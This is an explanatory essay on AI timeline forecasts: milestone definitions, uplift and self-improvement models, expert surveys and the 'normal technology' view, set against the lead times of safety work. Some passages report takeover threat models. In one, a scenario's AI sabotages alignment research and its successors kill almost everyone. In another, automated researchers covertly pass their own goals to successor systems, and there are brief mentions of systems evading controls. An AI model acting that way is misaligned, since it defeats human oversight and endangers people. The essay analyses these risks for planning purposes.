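# Do AI timelines justify building safety foundations now?

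## What is being forecast, and what it is meant to justify

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. AI researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published timelines with dates ranging from 2027 into the next century. People cite these dates when they decide how much to spend on AI safety, which laws to pass and which careers to enter. Others object that nobody can predict these dates accurately enough to plan around them.

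A timeline should be a probability distribution over the dates when a milestone might be reached, with some probability left for "never". The milestone should be defined clearly enough that people could later agree on whether it had happened. "AGI by 2030" meets neither requirement. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means an AI that can do almost everything people can do, but different speakers draw the line in different places. The date is also ambiguous, because 2030 could be the most likely year, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, or the earliest year the speaker takes seriously.

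### The milestones

The narrowest milestones in common use compare AI with the staff of AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has mostly replaced the term AGI with a series of more precise milestones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The main difference between the two is "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning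 from the results.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a higher capability level, at which a system matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If such a system were placed in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

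Barnett (2020), *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, is a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. It counts a single system as "general AI" if the system passes four tests, which are listed in full on Manifold, a prediction market with a copy of the question. The system must pass as human for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari when given suitable robotic hardware, average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises this definition as both too strict and too lenient. It argues that the robotics test makes the definition harder to meet than automating remote work, but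 that none of the tests requires long independent projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Surveys of experts tend to define the milestone by comparison with human workers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second, "full automation of labor", when machines could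 do the same for every occupation.

Transformative AI is the broadest and vaguest of these ideas. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that changes civilisation as a whole, for instance by doubling the pace of science and technology or by being able to take over from humanity if its aims were wrong. He picks this threshold because most plans need to have produced results by then. That is a sensible reason, but forecasters could argue for years over whether an AI is able to take over the world, whereas they can check whether a robot has built a model car.

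The dates below are the latest that each group gave for its own milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 |
| General AI (four tests) | Metaculus, December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Transformative AI | Ord, March 2026 | 2038 |
| High-level machine intelligence (all tasks) | Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | 2047 |
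| AGI (non-physical work, with a cost limit) | Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| Full automation of labor (all occupations) | Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from people forecasting different events. Two people who name 2028 and 2100 may hold the same view if the first means the year AI replaces a company's programmers and the second means the year it replaces every human occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three targets that forecasters often blur: what a system can do, whether anyone has put it to work, and whether society has changed as a result. Years or decades could lie between them. Forecasts also depend a good deal on how capable the AI must be. In October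 2025, the Metaculus page showed August 2027 for "weakly general" AI and October 2033 for general AI.

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations is harder to explain. Occupations are more or less bundles of tasks, and both questions were about what would be feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but suggest that respondents may have read "occupations" as including physical work, or that naming particular jobs first (surgeon, truck driver) made people more cautious. The form of the question also had a large effect, so an answer such as "2047" partly reflects how the question was asked. When the researchers fixed the probabilities and asked for years, the even-odds date for all tasks was 17 years off. When they fixed the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years off.

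Forecasters would still disagree about timelines if all this were cleared up. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Ord gives an example in which three forecasters considered the same milestone. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each drew a probability distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same general shape and overlapped a lot.

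### One forecast, several numbers

That shape explains a second kind of false disagreement. Ord works through Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for TED-AI. Let F(t) be the chance that TED-AI has arrived by date t. F starts near zero and rises over time.

- The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. Kokotajlo's was 2030.
- The 80% interval runs from the date at which F reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%. His ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.
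- The mode is the single likeliest year, where F climbs fastest. His was 2028.

The mode comes before the median because the distribution is lopsided. Arrival cannot happen before today, but it can slip by any number of years, so the chances bunch up early and then trail off in a long tail. At the peak in 2028 F had reached only 27%. Kokotajlo thus held that 2028 was the likeliest year and also that TED-AI would probably not have arrived by then. Ord cuts the same curve into American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Planning for the likeliest term alone would mean ignoring nearly two-thirds of the forecast. (Kokotajlo has since moved much earlier, and he and his colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.)

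Newspapers have already confused these numbers. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and colleagues published a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released new forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers wrongly compared the old mode with a new median and announced a delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares medians and does show a delay of perhaps two and a half years, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI moving from 2028 to the end of 2030.

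People who never compare their probability distributions can talk past each other. One says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord points out that both statements are true on his distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

### Safety foundations and lead times

Safety foundations are the research, skills, institutions and working practices that take time to build and must exist before dangerous AI systems do. The lead time of such work is the time from starting it until it protects anyone. Nobody has measured lead times very carefully, so the figures below are rough judgements.

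Incident reporting is probably the quickest to set up. Within weeks, a company can start logging when its systems evade a control or do damage, and a scheme that covers rival companies mostly needs a common format and a body to receive the reports. Outside evaluators can also get access within months, since a contract is enough to let them test a model before release. Training competent evaluators and developing good tests takes longer, and the tests become outdated. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of the scale on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. They also want AI companies to start tracking now, in a standard form, how much of their own research AI is doing. They see a commercial obstacle to this, because no company wants to be alone in collecting figures that might invite regulation.

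Security mainly aims to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that is effectively the model itself. Tightening the rules about which employees can access the file takes months. Holding off a determined foreign intelligence service may require new hardware and buildings, which would take years.

The slowest foundations to build are those that depend on people and on law. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, has no timetable, and neither does research on how to monitor systems that might hide what they are doing. Both need trained staff. Ord lists doctorates, major career changes, new organisations and new research fields among the projects that produce results only after several years. His example of a field is AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle AI. Allan Dafoe was trying to found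 it about ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. Legal powers, such as a regulator's right to inspect a model or block its release, require a legislature to pass a law and an agency to hire people who can use it.

A foundation helps only if it is ready in time. The chance of that is 1 − F(now + lead time), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, work with a lead time of one year had about a 90% chance of being ready before TED-AI, compared with about 50% for four years and about 10% for 25 years. On Ord's later median for transformative AI, even a twelve-year project has a 50% chance. The same forecast can therefore favour safety work with a short lead time and count against work with a long one.

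### How "short" and "long" changed their meaning

People were already linking timelines to preparation before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, as Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes in her newsletter, *Rising Tide* (Toner, 2025). Having "short timelines" then meant thinking that extremely advanced AI might arrive in as little as 10 or 20 years. People in this camp wanted to start preparing immediately, because safety research, international agreement and better company security could take years or decades. The "long timelines" camp saw no sign that such AI would arrive in, say, the next 30 years, and wanted to focus on existing harms such as bias and surveillance. In 2016, one author wrote 8,500 words to justify claiming a greater than 10% chance of such AI by 2036.

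Toner remarks that this debate made sense, because preparing for the technology would have been a waste of time if it was still far off. But many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, as the "short" camp used to, and "short" now means a few years or less. Anyone who accepted the old argument for starting early should therefore accept it now even on a "long" timeline.

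The shift toward earlier dates is clearest on Metaculus. In 2020 its forecasters put general AI about 50 years away. By February 2025 their median was April 2030, about five years away, with the middle half of the distribution running from late 2026 to 2038. The median then moved later, to 2033, where 80,000 Hours still found it in February 2026. By this December it had returned to April 2030, now less than three and a half years away.

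A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in technology circles, and said a room of computational physicists had recently laughed at the idea that AI might soon do their jobs. The objection has some force against Metaculus, whose forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, but less against the survey by Grace and colleagues, who wrote to thousands of authors at the main academic venues. The date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do all tasks barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then fell to 2047 in 2023.

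### Evidence for a date, and evidence for an act

Whether a forecast justifies an action depends on how well the evidence supports any particular date and how much support the action needs before it is worth taking. Sarma and colleagues treat a forecast as only one input to a decision, alongside the decision-maker's values, available options, limits on money and authority, and appetite for risk. An official and a venture capitalist could accept the same probability distribution and still act differently.

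People who treat these questions as one tend to make one of two mistakes. They may take poor evidence for a date as a reason to do nothing, or take the size of the danger as evidence that the date is near. An incident log costs little and is useful with the systems that companies already run, so even someone who trusts no forecast could have reason to start one. A student who gives up a doctorate because there will be no time to use it is relying much more on the date being right.

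## The case that transformative AI is probably a few years away

If Lifland and colleagues are right, that student has about a year. In their 10 November 2026 update, they all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave only even odds of a SAR arriving before 2029.

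The main reason for the change was a report on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that Anthropic's progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

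To speed up overall progress by 1.7x, AI has to multiply employees' productivity by a good deal more than 1.7x, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't add any. The team published in a hurry and admits that its modelling may contain errors, but doubts that any would change the broad conclusion.

### How coding automation could lead to superintelligence

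The reasoning behind these dates is older than METR's report. The AI Futures Project built its model around a sequence in which AI takes over coding, then the judgement that directs research, and then its own improvement.

To forecast the end of human coding, the December 2025 version started from METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The team extended the trend and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then adjusted the curve for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which would push the date back, and for AI help with research, which would bring it forward. A theoretical argument also favors an earlier date. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so at some point the curve should rise towards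 infinity. When Kokotajlo replaced the faster-than-exponential curve that this argument supports with a plain exponential one and left his other settings alone, the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034.

A company with an Automated Coder would still need human researchers. The AI could set up experiments very quickly, but the company's chips would limit how many it could run, so further gains in coding speed would matter less and less. Research taste helps because it raises the value of each experiment. How soon a SAR follows depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is by then, and how quickly that taste improves. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 model matched "expert humans" at research taste. However, P-Zero used tasks with checkable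 answers, and many of the hard choices in research can't be checked for months.

Once AI has replaced the human researchers, each generation of AI builds the next. This is recursive self-improvement, and it could either speed up or peter out. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. The team measures the balance between these effects with a ratio, b, which is the time AI takes to double its contribution to research speed divided by the time the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

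d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) months.

If, for illustration, the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take 13 months with a b of 0.7 and nearly nine years with a b of 1.2. The team used roughly 0.7 for *AI 2027*. By December 2025 its median was 1.2, although b was below 1 in 38% of its simulations. The four-month example counts only improvements in taste, and the full model predicts faster progress because it also includes more chips and better coding. Still, the example shows why a SAR in 2027 would not guarantee TED-AI in the same year.

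In the model, early arrival and fast self-improvement tend to occur together because some of the same settings drive both. In simulations where AI became a superhuman coder in 2027, b was below about 0.7 in 35% of cases, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo is not sure this link is real. He suspects that if the milestones come late, companies will have so many chips by then that the final stage could be extremely fast.

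Kokotajlo is also not convinced that current methods lack some essential ingredient, because researchers have overcome one supposed limit after another over the past ten years. He takes two limits seriously: AI systems do not keep learning on the job as people do, and they need far more data than people to learn the same thing. But he thinks much larger versions of current systems might automate AI research anyway, and the automated researchers could then work on whatever was still missing.

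### The uplift model

By August 2026 the team preferred to forecast the Automated Coder from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The uplift at which human programmers stop being worth employing is easier to guess than the time horizon at which a company could do without them. Nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Lifland and colleagues describe a simple version with three inputs. Let u be the uplift now, U the uplift of an Automated Coder, and D the time in which (uplift − 1) doubles. The model subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all. The time until the Automated Coder arrives is then

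D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a current uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1). Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028 counting from mid-August 2026. The other dates below come from changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Months needed | Automated Coder arrives |
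|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Target of 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target matters least, since using the full AI Futures Model's median of 32x instead of 20x adds less than four months. The current uplift is much less certain. Anthropic's staff estimated 4x in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thinks its own numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the survey and the study figures.

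The doubling time is the least certain input. It rests largely on reports from Anthropic employees, who put uplift at 1.25x with one model and 4x with a later one, Mythos Preview. The later model came into internal use less than half a year after the first and was released publicly seven months after it. Over those seven months, (uplift − 1) rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. But Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the team dated it as if it had arrived when the trend predicted, which lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, partly because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, felt that progress was slower.

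Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and these two are different statistics. The first is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Staff probably also overestimate how much AI helps them. This wouldn't affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated by the same proportion, but it would if they exaggerated more as they grew more enthusiastic.

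In the simple model's favour, pessimistic inputs do not delay the date by much. Someone who takes METR's lowest figure of 1.04x and also assumes an eight-month doubling time still gets an Automated Coder in July 2032. To get a date in the 2040s, a sceptic has to argue that the exponential trend itself will not hold.

The full model is more complex and usually predicts faster progress. (Uplift − 1) doubles more quickly as the Automated Coder approaches, and AI help with research feeds back into the growth of capabilities. The team also made separate forecasts from time horizons and from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, though the team expects revenue growth to slow. All three methods gave similar dates, which made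 Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. That agreement deserves only modest weight, because the team chose many of the inputs by judgement. They say they may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already believed, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift inputs.

Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model but gave very different forecasts in August. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They gave a 90% chance of it arriving by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. Lifland added time for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's forecasts were overconfident. He worried, among other things, that AI systems' poor judgement and unreliable alignment might become the bottleneck, stalling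 uplift even as their technical skill improved.

### The November extrapolations

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues tried several quick ways of forecasting a SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
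| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The taste method gives two dates, one that allows for uncertainty in its inputs and one that doesn't. The index method extrapolates a recent trend in which each extra point has added more uplift than the one before. It gives December 2027 if people's own reports of uplift are accurate, or July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoff, gets superintelligence in around a year, but only by assuming that AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, so his result isn't evidence that it will.

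February 2027 is the most striking date in the table and probably the least reliable. The team got it by keeping only the simulations that matched the 1.7x speed-up. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But even on Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached 1.7x by November, so the date comes from the far tail of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. If the model is wrong in some other way, the filter may have picked out the settings that best mask the error. The team looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted arrival moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x over six months is slower than in most of the simulations that had passed the first filter.

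The other methods are cruder, but most of them ignore any further acceleration from automation, which may make their dates too late. They agree on late 2027, but they draw heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's own chart of automation, and people's reports of how much AI helps them. A mistake about what is happening inside one company could therefore shift several of these dates at once.

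### What AI company leaders and other forecasters expect

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all forecast AGI within five years. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company target is weaker evidence than a forecast, but this one falls within a few months of most of the dates above.

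In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that "powerful AI" is likely if AI's scaling laws hold for only another year or two. By powerful AI he means something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He says the scaling laws predict an exponential rise in general cognitive ability as computing power grows, and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. Researchers have mostly measured a steady fall in the errors models make when predicting text, so the claim that this trend will lead to a country of geniuses needs a separate argument.

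Company heads see unreleased models before anyone else does, but they also have investors to impress, which is a good reason to discount their predictions of imminent success. That motive explains less well why Amodei called for his own industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly the summer, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up.

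Outside the companies, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

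### What the dates depend on

For a SAR to arrive in 2027, METR's estimate has to be roughly right, and AI has to be the main cause of the acceleration. The recent trend then has to continue for about another year without being slowed by a shortage of chips, data or easy problems. AI also has to acquire research taste in open-ended work, where taste is hardest to test. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This supports the forecast, but a bottleneck could still appear at a higher level of automation.

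For TED-AI to arrive before 2028, self-improvement also has to be fast enough to fit into the months left after a SAR arrives, and skill at AI research has to carry over to nearly every other kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from AI research ability to general ability very rough, and says that data support only some of its model's settings and the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo does not trust the model very much on the date when coding is automated, and he trusts it even less on the speed of self-improvement.

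Since August, the AI Futures Project has also forecast what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow development would therefore forecast a later date, even if they agree with the team on every technical question.

### Why an early date makes safety work urgent

People who hold this view worry most about the moment when AI takes over AI research. Lifland explains in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, that if the systems doing the research have goals of their own, they can build those goals into the next generation, with no human researcher left in the process to notice. In the worse ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a company sees signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research but carries on because a Chinese rival is only a few months behind. The AI's successors eventually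 run the economy and then kill almost everyone.

In the better ending, the company uses its few months' lead to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this happens to work. Lifland says the authors also tried to write an ending in which alignment takes much longer to solve, but gave up because they could not find a realistic political story that left enough time. This is stronger evidence about their assumptions than about the world, but it helps explain why they put so much weight on starting early. They think a company that waits for clear evidence of danger will have only months to respond.

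Under the November forecast, a safeguard that isn't ready until the end of 2027 has a 35–65% chance of coming too late for TED-AI. Safety foundations that take longer to build, such as trained researchers and new laws, would probably not be ready in time unless someone delays the AI.

This is why Lifland and colleagues ask for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They believe that companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that if a company trains one soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown would probably need China's agreement. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed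 set on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Amodei shares this urgency but thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. As a first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving later models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

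Much of this dispute is about how long alignment will take. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, superintelligence in 2030 would also come too soon, so the case for starting now does not depend on the forecast for 2027.

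## The case that it is more likely decades away

Most AI experts on one regular forecasting panel think even 2030 is too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects predictions from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as from members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of these superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions, so it is unclear how far their skill carries over to AI.

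### The 2026 expert panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, meaning commercially available AI that beats the 2025 performance of 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

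These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so they make it look closer than the panel thinks it is. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds at around 2057. (This is only approximate, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

The definition is also very strict, because a single occupation in which humans stay ahead is enough to delay AGI. An AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company but was a mediocre tax lawyer would not count. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are forecasts about the panel as well as about AI. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises this problem about another of the institute's questions.

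The institute reports a change since 2025 only for a different question, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

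Those changes are small, but the experts now give a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, meaning it would matter at least as much as farming. The same panel expects AGI in about the middle of the century. People who cite 2050 as a reason to relax tend to leave out the 2040 forecast.

The panel also gave its answers six months before METR's report on Anthropic. AI was already advancing faster than the panel expected on at least one measure. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

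### AI as normal technology

The panel gives dates, but the best-known explanation for why change should be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect people to absorb AI over decades, as happened with electricity, and they object to treating it as a separate species that might slip out of human control.

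In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan describes four stages, using software engineering as his example:

1. Researchers improve the underlying models, which is happening very quickly.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as agents that write code.
3. Early users find out how to work with the products. Programmers started with "vibe coding", which meant describing what they wanted and trusting the result, and have since developed more careful methods.
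4. Organisations, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. Narayanan thinks this takes decades and has not really started, even in software.

The full economic effect comes only after the last stage, so better models do not bring it forward by much. Narayanan's main example is the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric generator and changed nothing else gained little. The gains came when they rearranged the whole building around the assembly line, which also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. The whole change took about 40 years. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) similarly argues that electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers who were willing to redesign theirs.

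Some evidence suggests that people are slow to use what AI can already do. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, pointed out that at one time fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day. Those models were much better at hard problems, and paying users had already bought access to them.

But slow users may also have noticed something that benchmarks don't measure. Narayanan's group measured the reliability of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that scores 70% always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can hand those tasks over. If it fails at random on three attempts in ten, somebody has to check everything. None of the agent benchmarks the group examined distinguished between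 these two cases.

Unreliability matters more as jobs get longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) had workers evaluate AI on thousands of tasks and found steady improvement across many kinds of work. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. But success here means only work of "minimally sufficient quality", and even a 3% failure rate is too high for many jobs.

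Narayanan also argues that AI speeds up only part of what programmers do. They decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then test it, maintain it and take responsibility for it. He puts the writing and debugging at perhaps a third of the work. If he is right, even an AI that did this part instantly could make a programmer at most 1.5 times as productive:

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

In Kokotajlo's forecast, the Automated Coder corresponds to a 20x uplift. AI could reach that only by doing most of the deciding and checking as well as the coding. This is a serious objection to extrapolating from coding speed alone, though weaker for AI companies than for most others, because a researcher who writes code for an experiment has no customers to consult and may never need to maintain the code.

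### What Narayanan now thinks about self-improvement

The July keynote is also Narayanan's fullest recent answer to people who expect AI to start improving itself. He takes the companies' plans seriously and thinks they can achieve recursive self-improvement in the lab. However, he treats it as separate from humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, which people often expect to follow automatically.

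He thinks self-improvement would mostly affect qualities that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and would do less for creativity. He calls his ideas about creativity hypotheses that need testing. Greater intelligence would not remove some other limits. A new medical treatment often needs trials that involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. For most other tasks, he thinks human performance depends more on learning and tools than on biology, so better AI will also improve human performance.

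His position seems to have softened a little. In the earlier remarks quoted by O'Reilly, he did not expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception to the slow pattern. In July he said that the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as one possible cause. He still isn't very worried about it. But if the framework holds only until a discontinuity, its success so far cannot rule one out in 2027.

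Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, complained that some readers had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. They found this strange because one product is weak evidence about a process that takes decades. By the same reasoning, an impressive model shouldn't change many minds either. METR's report is harder to dismiss this way because it is about how fast a company is doing research, where a discontinuity might start.

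### Erdil's argument from revenue and computing power

Ege Erdil wrote the most detailed argument that advanced AI itself, not only its effects, will take decades. He was then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He clearly takes automation seriously, since Fortune reported that he soon left for Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and he now works at Google DeepMind.

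In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, or roughly 2045, and a 30% chance of it happening within ten years. No benchmark measures the ability to do every remote job, so he chose to extrapolate the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips.

Erdil then estimated how much revenue full automation would bring in. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide, but he cut this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If it grew linearly, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil chose a path in between, with the growth rate falling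 by about 30% with each doubling.

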